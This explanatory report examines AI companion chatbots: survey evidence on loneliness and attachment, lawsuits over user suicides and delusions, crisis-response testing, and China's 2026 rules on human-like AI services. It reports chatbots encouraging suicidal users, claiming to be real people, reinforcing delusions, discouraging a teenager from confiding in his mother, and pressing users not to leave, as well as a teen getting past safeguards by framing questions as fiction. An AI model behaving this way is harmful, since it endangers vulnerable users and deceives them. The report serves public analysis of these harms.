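Regulators in Italy and China acted to protect users, and some users lost a partner as a result. *"Death" of a Chatbot* similarly describes Character.AI's 2025 decision to stop minors from chatting freely with its characters as both necessary and harmful. Such harm counts against these measures but does not prove them wrong. Taking away a companion that is harming someone may hurt that person now and help them later, and a regulator who looks only at the farewell posts will miss any later benefit.

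Much of the damage also depended on how companies responded. The Italian order concerned Italians' data and children's access to sexual content, yet Replika changed the companions of adults around the world. China's rules do not ban companions, and ByteDance kept Maoxiang running. The rules require reminders after two hours of continuous use and intervention when a user shows signs of dependence. The companies may have found it cheaper or safer to drop a feature from a general-purpose app than to monitor millions of conversations for distress. Regulators can expect some companies to make that choice, and could set terms for closing a service as well as for running one.

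Replika eventually let existing users keep the old version and gave newcomers the new one, which avoids most of the grief. This works well if the danger lies mainly in starting such a relationship, but if the relationship itself is dangerous, it leaves the people most at risk unprotected. The dilemma is smaller if a rule is introduced early, before many people have a companion they would mourn.

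## Surveys of users and the general public

Nobody knows how many people are attached to an AI companion, and survey results vary widely depending on the question. In November 2026 the polling company Gallup and a laboratory at Boston Children's Hospital published a study of people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. It had 15,925 participants, according to a Russian newspaper (Век, *Исследование*, 2026). Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reports that 82% had used AI to look up information, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Gault also writes that 33% "said they had an AI companion", which is a stronger claim, because someone who talked to ChatGPT for company one evening has used AI as a companion but might not say they have one.

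Common Sense Media (2026), an American non-profit, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,211 Americans aged 9 to 17. According to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), 36% of 9-year-olds had used one, as had 55% of 11-year-olds and 73% of 13-year-olds. These figures combine chatbots with companions, so they would include a child who had only asked ChatGPT a factual question. Few of the children seemed devoted to AI. Only 11% of teenage users and 15% of younger users enjoyed it "a lot", and 4% chose ChatGPT as the one platform they couldn't live without.

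Even within one survey, estimates of AI companion use depend on how narrowly use is defined. Common Sense Media surveyed American teenagers in 2025. Roughly three-quarters had used an AI companion, and more than half used one at least a few times a month (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Living with AI Companions*). But only one in three used them for social interaction and relationships (Gallagher, 2025, *1 in 3 Teens Are Using AI Companions for Social Interaction*).

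Surveys by other organisations use different wordings. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) covers a survey of 5,500 American schoolchildren by the JED Foundation, a mental health charity. Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026) covers a survey by the youth organisation Young Life. The table also includes figures from YouthLink Scotland's *Generation Isolation 2025* (2025) and Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026).

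| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | Aged 15–22, 16 countries | Using AI as a companion | 33% |
| Young Life | Adolescents and young adults, 11 countries | Having an AI companion | More than a third |
| YouthLink Scotland | Young people | Turning to a chatbot for "advice, company or support" | 39% |
| JED Foundation | Aged 9–17, American schools | Using chatbots for schoolwork and also for company or when distressed | Nearly two-thirds |
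| Elon University | American adults who use the internet | Significant social or emotional interactions with AI | 27% |

Wording does not explain all of the variation. The question about "advice, company or support" was broader than Gallup's question about advice, but its figure was lower, at 39% compared with 68%. The surveys also covered different ages and countries and were conducted at different times.

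In the Elon survey, a third of the adults who interacted with AI socially or emotionally considered it a friend, which is about 9% of all American adults online. That is sixty times the 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users in whom OpenAI found signs of heightened attachment, but OpenAI was looking for attachment that seemed to harm people's lives, whereas people use the word "friend" easily. According to Gault, almost half of young Australians with AI friends rated the relationship as high quality, compared with 12% of their Polish counterparts. This difference may reflect the relationships themselves or how generously people in each country rate them.

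### Warm bonds and less loneliness

The most favourable results about attachment come from China. *Pathways of long-term AI virtual companion app use on users' attachment emotions* (Liu, Lo and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 612 people about their use of companion apps. Those who used an app more often were more attached to their companion (0.44). More attached users were less lonely (−0.32), had higher well-being (0.41) and had a clearer sense of who they were (0.51). These numbers are in standard deviations, so people one standard deviation above average in use were typically 0.44 standard deviations above average in attachment.

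Liu and colleagues arrange the measures in a chain that runs from use to attachment and from attachment to loneliness. To find how strongly the two ends are linked through the middle, one multiplies the steps:

0.44 × (−0.32) ≈ −0.14.

If using AI more makes people more attached to it, and attachment makes them less lonely, then raising use by one standard deviation would lower loneliness by 0.14 standard deviations through attachment. Zhao and colleagues found that people who gave up AI became less lonely, a slightly smaller effect in the opposite direction.

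The same numbers could arise even if companions had no effect on loneliness. Among 200 people who download an app, half might be lonely and half not. Those with good friendships might warm to others easily, including to a companion, so more of them would report a warm bond. People with a warm bond would then open the app more often.

| Invented users | Report a warm bond | Use the app often |
|---|---|---|
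| 100 people who are not lonely | 66 | 57 |
| 100 people who are lonely | 34 | 43 |

With groups of equal size, the correlation is the difference between the two shares. For loneliness and a warm bond it is 0.34 − 0.66 = −0.32, and for loneliness and frequent use it is 0.43 − 0.57 = −0.14. In this invented example, 72 of the 100 people with a warm bond use the app often, compared with 28 of the other 100, so the correlation between a warm bond and frequent use is 0.72 − 0.28 = 0.44. A researcher who saw only these answers could conclude that the app relieves loneliness, although it has helped nobody in the example.

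Liu and colleagues report that their model fits the data well, but good fit doesn't show which way the effects run. A chain of this kind implies the same correlations when all its arrows are reversed. The study concerns long-term users, but each person answered the questionnaire only once, so it can't settle the direction either. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, a review of research on dependence on conversational AI, makes this point about such studies in general. The sample also leaves out anyone who found a companion useless and deleted it.

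### When users are lonelier, and when they are not

In the Gallup study, young people who used AI as a friend were lonelier than those who did not. Gallup's researchers caution that their data cannot explain the link. Trouble at home is one possible explanation. *New youth study points beyond phones in New York’s mental health debate* (2026) reports that young people's well-being was more closely associated with safety at home, family finances and supportive relationships than with online habits. For example, a girl who is afraid of her stepfather may feel lonely and talk to an AI because of that fear.

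The JED Foundation found that students who used AI when in emotional distress had worse mental health and were more likely to have had suicidal thoughts. This link is partly a result of how the question is framed, because only students who experience distress can use AI when distressed. It would be more useful to compare equally distressed students who did and did not turn to a chatbot.

The apparent contradiction between the Gallup and Chinese results may come from their different comparisons. Gallup compared users with non-users, while Liu and colleagues compared more attached people with less attached ones. Lonely people may be more likely to start using a companion, and users who bond warmly with it may still be less lonely than those who don't.

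A survey of older people found the opposite on both points. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* (Chen, Yang and Chang, 2026) surveyed 427 people aged 60 or over in Guangzhou, 168 of whom used AI for company. Users scored 1.2 points lower than non-users on a short loneliness questionnaire, after adjustment for health, household and experience with technology. But among users, each additional point on a measure of emotional dependence was associated with 0.75 points more loneliness.

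Dependence may partly explain the difference from Liu's findings. Chen and colleagues define it as reliance that brings emotional disruption or loss of control, such as distress when the system is unavailable. Someone can be fond of a companion without depending on it in this way. Loneliness could also produce the dependence, because lonely people have fewer alternatives and so more reason to be upset when the system fails.

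Older users may have been less lonely than non-users because the companion helped them, or because the people who showed them how to use it also kept them company. A grandson who visits on Sundays and sets up the app, for example, would reduce loneliness on his own. Chen and colleagues measured how many family members and friends people could rely on, which partly accounts for such support, but they did not measure how good the visits were. They also did not draw a random sample, so the 39% who used AI for company cannot be used to estimate how common such use is among older people in Guangzhou.

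The gap between users and non-users was widest among people with few family members and friends to rely on, at 1.6 points at the lower quartile of social connection and 0.7 at the upper quartile. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large Japanese study with a similar pattern, in which the association between companion use and higher well-being was strongest among very lonely people. Both results are more consistent with the idea that companions make up for missing company than with the amplifier effect proposed by Pang and colleagues. However, well-connected people are seldom very lonely, which leaves less room for any difference to appear among them.

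Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and found that the amount of use did not directly predict loneliness. Neuroticism (a tendency to worry and feel low), the size of people's social networks and problematic use were better predictors, and the full model explained about half of the variation in loneliness. Heavy use could still make people lonely by reducing their number of friends, but a comparison of people with equally many friends would not show this effect.

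### Attachment style and age

Averages can also hide opposite reactions to loneliness. Ciriello, Gal and Turel (2026), in *Not a Silver Bullet for Loneliness*, asked 277 active users about their attachment style, their loneliness and how intimate they felt with their companion. The four attachment styles were secure, anxious, avoidant and ambivalent, with ambivalent people alternating between wanting closeness and withdrawing from it.

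Lonelier users felt less intimate with their companion if they were securely attached, but more intimate if they were avoidant or ambivalent. The results for anxious users were mixed. Ciriello and colleagues suggest that avoidant people can accept closeness from a companion because they control it and nobody makes demands in return. This fits the account of the avoidant student who told Lin and Hou that ChatGPT was a crutch. Loneliness may separate the avoidant people who confide in AI from those who keep it at a distance too.

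The opposite patterns would partly cancel out in a survey that ignored attachment style, which may be why Kasturiratna and Hartanto found that lonelier people were no more attached to AI overall. But splitting 277 people among four attachment styles leaves small groups, and a pattern that differs between small groups often fails to replicate.

Older users reported more intimacy than younger ones even when they were not especially lonely, so something other than loneliness must attract them. One possibility, suggested by De Freitas, is that older people have fewer others to care for. Another is that few older people try an AI companion, so those who do are unusually keen. The survey measured intimacy, not well-being, so it doesn't show whether these bonds were good for users.

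### Surveys that follow the same people

Among these surveys, those that question the same people repeatedly give the best evidence on whether loneliness or companion use comes first. Suppose two women use chatbots equally in January, but one feels more isolated. If she uses them more than the other woman by May, and this is typical, loneliness came before the additional use. Researchers can also start with two equally isolated women, one of whom uses chatbots more, and see whether she is the more isolated one in May. Both patterns could appear, in which case loneliness and chatbot use would increase each other.

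The strongest study of this kind, *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026), followed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia for a year, far longer than the four-week trial by Fang and colleagues. According to *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026), the 2,149 participants had an average age of 40 and could answer up to four surveys, four months apart. At each survey, between 26% and 30% had recently used a chatbot for social purposes, and the average frequency of such use did not change significantly over the year.

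Folk and Dunn, who measured emotional isolation with a single question, found that people who felt more isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later. People who increased their use then tended to feel more isolated at the next survey. This is the vicious circle that critics of AI companions fear. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, however, people who felt less connected still went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection.

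The evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots is therefore stronger than the evidence that chatbots make them lonelier. Answers to a single question vary more with mood and misreading than scores on a broad measure do. But people can start to feel isolated well before they lose touch with anyone, and a broad, stable measure might miss that change. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution. "Social purposes" also included asking for advice on life decisions, so many of the users may not have been using anything like a companion.

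Folk and Dunn also asked about major events such as a break-up or a move, and found that people did not use chatbots more after them. Such events are therefore unlikely to explain the link, although questions about them would not detect a friendship that faded gradually.

The two-way link between distress and AI use may be clearer among children. The psychologist Anne Maheux told NPR that preliminary data suggest that troubled children seek out AI and that it may make their troubles worse.

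*Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* surveyed Chinese students three times. Students who felt supported by chatbots at the second survey were less lonely at the third. But feeling supported also predicted more anxiety about dealing with people, which in turn predicted more loneliness. The researchers tried a stricter analysis that separates a student's usual level of anxiety from temporary rises and falls, but it did not reach a stable solution. The link between support and anxiety may therefore only mean that shy students generally rely on chatbots more.

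Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Unlike most participants in the trials, these people had all chosen to use a companion service. Heavy users mostly remained heavy users. A year later, they also used chatbots more for companionship and disclosed more about themselves than lighter users who had started at the same levels of both. This somewhat supports the idea that attachment can grow out of use that began for other reasons.

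The paper's subtitle states that sustained companionship "predicts lower well-being", but the prediction is weak. Heavier use at the start had a direct link of −0.03 with well-being a year later, which could easily be chance. It had another −0.03 through continued heavy use. Together,

−0.03 + (−0.03) = −0.06,

so people one standard deviation above average in use ended the year about 0.06 standard deviations lower in well-being than others who had started out equally well. With 439 people, that is hard to distinguish from no difference. The clearer link is between use and well-being at the end of the year, when both came from the same questionnaire, and it has the same problem of direction as any single survey.

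Heavier users and happier people were less likely to return for the second survey, and Zhang and colleagues could only partly correct for this. All participants had used Character.AI for more than a month when the study began, and half had used it for over a year, so their starting scores already reflected any harm or benefit from their first weeks.

### Friends and partners

Most young people who use AI as a companion also have friends. In Gallup's survey, 33% of participants used AI as a companion, and about 93% of all participants reported at least one strong in-person friendship. Even if the other 7% all used AI as a companion, nearly four in five companion users (26 of every 33) would still have such a friendship. Young people with friends they knew only online were more likely to use AI for company, but Gallup could not tell whether AI supplemented or replaced other relationships.

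Having a good friend is compatible with seeing less of that friend. Zhang and colleagues found that heavier chatbot users spent less time with people in person (−0.17), and that people who spent less time with others had lower well-being (0.14). They conclude that lost human contact "mainly" explains why heavier users fared worse. Their own figures don't support this. The path through human contact comes to

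−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02,

while a link of −0.06 remains after human contact is taken into account. Time with people therefore explains roughly a quarter of the total. The remaining link was not statistically significant, but that does not make it zero, and it is the larger part.

The researchers also asked about time spent with other people only in the second survey, so they cannot show that chatbot use reduced it. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, people who gave up AI assistants saw others more often. This is better evidence that some of the link comes from AI use reducing human contact, though most of the trial's participants were not using AI for company.

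Many users of AI companions also have a partner. In the first survey by Zhang and colleagues, 59% of the Character.AI users were in a romantic relationship. Among people who started from similar levels, those who were single did not go on to use chatbots significantly more, or more intimately, than those with partners. Folk and Dunn found that break-ups were followed by lower social connection but not by more chatbot use. Losing a partner therefore doesn't seem to be a common reason people turn to AI companions.

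Zhang and colleagues surveyed only users, but they point out that partners and friends also lose company when users give their time to a companion. A survey of couples could examine whether companions make break-ups more likely, as in the case of the man on Zhihu whose girlfriend left him for an AI. It would have to question both partners every few months, because a user who has withdrawn from a partner may be the last to notice.

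## Case reports and lawsuits over severe harm

A survey of a few thousand people would probably miss a harm that affects one user in a hundred thousand, so evidence about the most severe outcomes comes from bereaved families, court filings and clinical papers.

In March 2023, a Belgian woman told journalists that her husband, who was in his thirties, had died by suicide after six weeks of conversation with Eliza, a chatbot on the app Chai. He was extremely anxious about climate change. In the messages she shared, Eliza asked why he had not acted sooner if he wanted to die, and promised that they would live together in paradise. Shu and colleagues, citing the Belga news agency, add that his feelings for Eliza had become stronger than those for his wife. Chai's founder acknowledged the death and said the company was making its model safer, partly by adding helpful text beneath conversations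 on dangerous subjects. The app still operates and was one of the six apps whose farewells De Freitas's team audited.

Shu and colleagues write that he died "under Eliza's influence". The messages support the narrower claim that Eliza responded to his suicidal thoughts with encouragement. They can't show that he would have lived if he had never used Eliza. His fears about the climate began before he used it, and the public has seen only the excerpts published in the press.

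### Sewell Setzer and Character.AI

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had grown close to characters on Character.AI, especially one based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. According to court documents described in Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, he was exchanging messages with a chatbot in the moments before his death, and it encouraged him to "come home" to it.

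His mother, Megan Garcia, sued in October 2024. She alleged that the company had no proper safeguards against such a relationship, that the relationship made her son withdraw from his family, and that the platform responded inadequately when he wrote about harming himself. Character.AI asked the court to dismiss the case, but the judge let it proceed in May 2025 and was "not prepared" at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech.

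"Come home" is an ordinary thing for a fictional lover to write, and the model may have produced it without detecting any danger. If so, the fault was in the design, which let the software continue the love story after a boy had expressed suicidal thoughts. The same could happen with any companion that puts staying in character ahead of responding to signs of distress.

Garcia settled her suit, so no jury will weigh this evidence unless somebody reopens the case. A court filing on 7 January 2026 showed that she had settled with Character.AI, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas (not the Harvard researcher), and Google, which now employs both men. The defendants also settled four cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. Fortune (2026) reports that the filings contain no admission of liability and that the parties did not disclose terms. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle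 lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the agreement or reopen the case for good cause. By then Character.AI had stopped minors from chatting freely with its characters, and it has since gone bankrupt.

### Adam Raine and ChatGPT

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and was soon confiding in it. He died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August.

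Fortune (2025) reports that Adam mentioned suicide 213 times in the conversations and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, while OpenAI's own systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm. The difference between the first two counts is weak evidence that ChatGPT pressed the subject on him, because a chatbot usually writes much more than its user, and a reply that gives the number of a suicide helpline also mentions suicide.

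OpenAI says ChatGPT directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. If there were about 100 such referrals, and each answered a different flagged message, some 270 flagged messages received no referral. The company's software could evidently detect the danger, but the conversations continued.

The parents' case rests largely on the claim that OpenAI can block a conversation, and does so when users ask for copyrighted material, but chose not to for self-harm (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). They also allege that ChatGPT gave their son harmful information, presented itself as the one who understood him, and discouraged him from telling his mother how he felt.

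In its answer, filed in November 2025, OpenAI calls the death a tragedy but denies that ChatGPT caused it. Claims Journal (2025) reports that the company argues Adam had shown serious risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for years before he used ChatGPT. The company also says he broke its terms of use by getting round its safeguards, and found information elsewhere. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", according to *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan*. OpenAI filed the fuller transcripts under seal, so outsiders cannot check which side's excerpts are more representative.

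Most of these claims could be true together. Adam may have been at risk for years, and ChatGPT may still have made his death more likely. OpenAI also relies on what he told the chatbot, including that people had ignored his cries for help. His messages are good evidence of how he felt, but not of what his family did. OpenAI says he sometimes presented his questions as research for a fictional character. A safeguard that a teenager can get past that easily is a poor one, whatever the terms of use forbid.

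### Thirty-three lawsuits

Other families and users sued OpenAI after the Raines did. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge granted a petition to coordinate twelve suits against the company so that one court could manage them. The petition discussed eight of the suits, and only five of those concerned a death, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) wrongly describes all twelve as wrongful-death suits. The five people who died were aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. Four of the suits allege that OpenAI broke California's law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide.

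The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that there were 33 coordinated suits by 1 December 2026. The family's suit concerns Mathias Habib, who died in April 2026 at age 15. His father alleges that dark philosophical discussions with ChatGPT led to his death. OpenAI had announced better safeguards the August before he died, so if the allegation is right, they did not protect him. The Raines' case is still pending.

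The rise from 12 suits to 33 doesn't necessarily mean that ChatGPT became more dangerous during the year. More families may have thought to check a relative's phone after reading about the Raines, and lawyers now know how to write such a complaint.

State governments have also sued OpenAI, starting with Florida in June 2026 and followed by eight more states on 14 October. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the eight states mainly accuse the company of claiming its products were safe when they were not. The states also cite the models' flattery and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI tried to make users dependent. It is easier to prove that OpenAI misled parents than that ChatGPT caused a death, because a state need not show what would have happened to a particular child without ChatGPT. A victory for the states would therefore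 not settle whether ChatGPT caused any deaths.

### Delusions in long conversations

Several of the suits concern delusions. Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old American, died by suicide in October 2025. His father's suit against Google alleges that the chatbot Gemini had convinced his son that he was on a secret mission to free his sentient AI wife. In a suit filed in San Francisco, a man with bipolar disorder says he shared intense delusions with ChatGPT and that it drove him deeper into them, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*. He alleges that ChatGPT worsened an existing illness rather than causing one.

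Journalists call this "AI psychosis", which is not a formal diagnosis. *AI in Psychotherapy* (Neacșu, 2026) reviews a clinical description of it. Patients have had paranoid and grandiose delusions, and delusions that unrelated events refer to them. Many also sleep and eat little, have extreme moods and don't question their beliefs. Patients can have these symptoms without believing that the chatbot is conscious. Neacșu points out that people had delusions about radios and satellites long before chatbots existed. Unlike a radio, however, a chatbot can tell users that their suspicions are well founded.

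A doctor treating such a patient would want to know whether the chatbot caused the illness or triggered an episode in someone already prone to it. The patient's history and the order of events help, but the order can mislead because people entering a manic episode often sleep little and talk a great deal. Ten hours a night with ChatGPT could be the first symptom of mania, or the lost sleep could help bring it on. Both could easily happen in the same person, with sleeplessness leading to more chatting and even less sleep.

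One of the coordinated suits concerns a 48-year-old man who was hospitalized with psychosis after long use of ChatGPT. He later resumed using it and then died by suicide. A relapse after returning to the chatbot would normally suggest that the chatbot was a cause, but he had also stopped therapy, which could explain a relapse by itself.

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Neacșu calculates that this is 630,000 of about 900 million weekly users. The review also says that 2.4 million messages a week show such signs, but that is ten times too high by its own numbers, since 0.01% of 2.4 billion is 240,000. OpenAI's estimate includes users with these signs whether or not ChatGPT contributed to them. Schizophrenia alone affects roughly one person in 300 worldwide (0.33%), so OpenAI would expect to find many such users even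 if ChatGPT had never worsened a delusion.

A person can hold a false belief about a chatbot without being delusional. In March 2025 Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man who had begun to have episodes of confusion, fell on his way to meet "Big sis Billie", a Meta chatbot with which he had exchanged romantic messages. He died of his injuries. The chatbot had repeatedly told him that it was real and had invited him to visit. The fall was an accident, but he made the journey because the chatbot claimed to be a person, and a company can prevent its chatbots from making that claim.

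### Testing how chatbots respond to a crisis

Researchers can measure how often a chatbot answers badly by asking it the same question repeatedly, while a lawsuit documents only one person's conversations. On the day the Raines sued, the journal *Psychiatric Services* published a RAND Corporation study of how ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude answer questions about suicide. Fortune (2025) reports that the study found a need for "further refinement" in all three. A Stanford study the same year found that chatbots sometimes make a mental health crisis worse. Companion apps also gave some poor replies to messages about self-harm in the Reddit screenshots analysed in *Illusions of Intimacy*.

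Tests that use isolated questions don't reproduce the conditions of the Raine case, which involved months of conversation. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken as a conversation gets longer, so a chatbot could pass every short test and still fail to protect a user who has confided in it for months. Neacșu also cites a study in which chatbots gave out harmful information after as few as three turns, despite their safeguards.

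ChatGPT has since improved somewhat, according to OpenAI. Neacșu reports that the company compared two generations of ChatGPT and found that the newer one referred people to help more often and flattered them less. OpenAI chose and scored the test itself, so outside researchers would need to repeat it with long conversations.

An appropriate reply from a chatbot may not be enough to prevent a suicide. A 29-year-old American woman died by suicide in February 2025, and her parents later found that she had confided for months in a ChatGPT persona called Harry. Harry had advised her to seek more help, which would count as an appropriate reply on most tests, but a human therapist who feared for her life could also have called someone.

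### Deaths, rescues and rates

Nobody can work out from these cases how often chatbots contribute to a death. Worldwide, about one person in 11,000 dies by suicide each year. If ChatGPT's weekly users died at that rate, the number of deaths among them in a year would be

900,000,000 ÷ 11,000 ≈ 82,000,

even if ChatGPT had no effect on any of them. Some of these people would have told it about their despair, and their families would find the conversations afterwards. A troubling transcript is therefore not proof that the chatbot made the difference, though what it wrote may still be indefensible.

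OpenAI can take little reassurance from the same calculation, because if ChatGPT raised its users' risk of suicide by just 1%, about 800 more of them would die each year. That is far more than the number of lawsuits, and no one could tell which deaths ChatGPT had caused. If it lowered the risk by 1%, it would prevent about as many deaths, and the people saved would be just as hard to identify.

People sue over harm, so court records leave out anyone a companion has helped, including anyone it may have kept alive. The student in Kunming credited Scaramouche with pulling her out of self-doubt, and companions may have helped other users more than that. Someone who says a companion kept them from harming themselves knows best how close they felt to doing it. But most people who think about suicide never attempt it, so even a sincere survivor can be wrong about what would have happened without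 the companion. Bereaved parents face the same uncertainty about whether their child would have lived without it.

Both accounts can be true of the same product, since a chatbot that comforts thousands of people late at night may also keep a teenager's secret when it shouldn't. Companies don't need to know which effect is larger before they correct the faults in these transcripts, such as discouraging a boy from talking to his mother. A companion can still be available all night without doing this.

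## Laws on human-like AI companions

Lawmakers have acted before better evidence was available. New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025, California's in January 2026, and China's, the most detailed of the three, in July 2026. The European Union has no law specifically for AI companions, but its AI Act and data protection rules apply to them.

### China's Interim Measures

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), published draft rules on 27 December 2025. Together with four other government bodies, it issued the final Interim Measures on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services* includes an English translation of all 32 articles.

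Article 2 limits the Measures to services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to offer the public "continuous emotional interaction". The rules cover these services in any medium, including text alone. Customer service, work assistants, education and similar services are exempt only if they involve no continuing emotional interaction, so a general-purpose chatbot isn't automatically exempt. *AI拟人化互动服务不得踩红线* (Cui, 2026), in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, reports that Sang Jitao, a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University, links the withdrawal of agents from Doubao and Qwen to their long-term memory and assigned characters, which can make users feel they are talking to a real person.

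Article 8 prohibits providers from "excessively catering to users, inducing emotional dependence or addiction", and harming users' real relationships. The wording seems to cover only conduct that does all three. If so, a regulator would have to show that a companion had damaged a friendship or a marriage, which researchers have struggled to establish even with hundreds of volunteers. Article 10 may be easier to apply because it concerns the company's aims. Providers must not aim to replace social contact, control users' minds or induce dependence. An internal target for hours of use could help prove such an aim.

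Under Article 13, if a user shows extreme emotion, the companion must try to calm them and encourage them to seek help. If a user clearly expresses an intention to self-harm or die, or faces a major financial loss, the provider must intervene and promptly contact a guardian or emergency contact, whose details Article 12 requires it to collect. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had to contact Adam Raine's parents once it detected a clear intention to die.

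Article 14 forbids virtual partners and virtual relatives for anyone under 18, even with a parent's consent. Other human-like services need a guardian's consent only if the child is under 14. Providers must take effective steps to identify minors and switch them to a "minor mode", in which parents can block particular characters and limit spending.

Adults gain some protection too. Article 19 requires companies to let users leave when they ask to, whether by button, voice or keyword, and bars companies from prolonging the conversation to keep them. Many of the pleas that De Freitas's team recorded when users said goodbye would probably break this rule, if "I have to go" counts as a request to leave. Article 20 requires providers to give notice before closing a service, or to announce the closure promptly if advance notice is impossible. It sets no minimum notice period and doesn't require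 providers to help users move a companion elsewhere or cope with losing it, as many users found in July.

Article 22 requires a security assessment, with a report to the provincial regulator, when a service launches and when it has more than 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. App stores must check that a companion app has completed its assessment before listing it.

Providers that break the Measures face the penalties set by other laws, if any apply. Otherwise, regulators can issue warnings and order corrections. If a provider refuses to comply or the case is serious, they can order it to stop the service and fine it 10,000–100,000 yuan. The fine rises to 100,000–200,000 yuan (about $15,000–30,000) if someone's life or health has been harmed.

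### Who must receive the two-hour reminder

English-language accounts disagree about who must receive the reminder that Article 18 requires after two hours of continuous use. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) and Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026) both describe the reminder as a duty towards users who show signs of excessive dependence. On this reading, a company would not have to remind anyone it had not identified as dependent.

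Article 18 contains two separate duties in one paragraph. When a provider notices signs of dependence, it must remind the user, with a pop-up or something equally conspicuous, that the content comes from an AI. It must also give time reminders to anyone who uses the service continuously, whether or not they show signs of dependence. A Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa puts the two duties in separate sentences, and Xinhua lists them separately. *给“AI陪伴”划定安全边界*, in the overseas edition of *People's Daily* (2026), quotes Chinese wording that also doesn't limit time reminders to users who show signs of dependence. That wording requires a reminder for every two hours, whereas the Geopolitechs translation could be read as requiring only one.

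The draft put the two duties in separate articles, and merging them probably caused the confusion. The duties can apply to different people. The company must send a reminder to a novelist who spends three hours writing a story with a companion, even if she feels nothing for it. Someone who is dependent but talks in twenty-minute bursts all day may never reach two continuous hours, and gets a reminder only if the company notices the dependence.

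### What changed from the draft

Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* translates the draft, which makes it possible to compare the two versions.

| Subject | Draft, December 2025 | Final Measures, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Emotional interaction | Continuing emotional interaction, with a list of exclusions |
| Companions for minors | Allowed with a guardian's consent | No virtual partners or relatives; consent for other services under 14 |
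| User who plans suicide | A person takes over the conversation, and the provider contacts the family | The provider intervenes and contacts the family |
| Simulated relatives for older users | Banned | No such ban |
| Training models on chats | Separate consent for all interaction data | Separate consent only for sensitive personal information |
| Guardian's right to have a minor's chats deleted | Included | Not included |
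| After two hours | A reminder to stop for a while | A reminder to watch the time |
| Fines | None | Up to 200,000 yuan |

Having a human take over the conversation in a crisis would have been difficult to organise for millions of users. *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) cites the scholar Jeremy Daum, who warned that a crisis could get worse if a stranger suddenly joined a conversation the user thought was private. Under the final rules, a company could let the AI continue the conversation while an employee calls a relative, such as the user's mother.

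Singer and Sheehan considered the rule on training data the most burdensome for companies, and correctly predicted that the CAC might soften it. Chinese companies had been using chats for training unless a user opted out. They can still do this with ordinary chats, but now need separate consent for sensitive information. Separating the two won't be easy, because people tell companions about their illnesses and debts in the same conversations as everyday matters like dinner.

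Geopolitechs objected to the guardian's right of deletion, giving the example of a 16-year-old who has confided in a virtual companion for years. A parent who thinks the teenager is addicted emails the company, and the company deletes the whole history. The final Measures avoid that situation, but the new ban on virtual partners can cause a similar loss. *“AI陪伴”新规落地* (2026), a report in *Beijing Daily*, describes a young user who chose "under 18" on one app and could no longer talk to long-standing characters, which also disappeared from the user's page.

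Dropping the ban on simulated relatives, by contrast, loosens the rules. A widow is now allowed to talk to a simulation of her late husband, and the provider's main duty to her is to guide her towards healthy use and warn her of the risks. The simulation might comfort her or prolong her grief. None of the trials with older people tested simulated relatives, so they don't show which is more likely.

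### The draft on digital virtual humans

A second set of Chinese rules, which the CAC published in draft on 3 April 2026, covers "digital virtual humans", the figures that users see. *Digital Human Information Services Regulated* (Tang, 2026) describes them as virtual figures that exist in non-physical environments and simulate human appearance. According to Huang Chunlin, a lawyer who has analysed the draft for retailers, they may also have a voice, a personality or the ability to interact, and either a person or a computer may control them.

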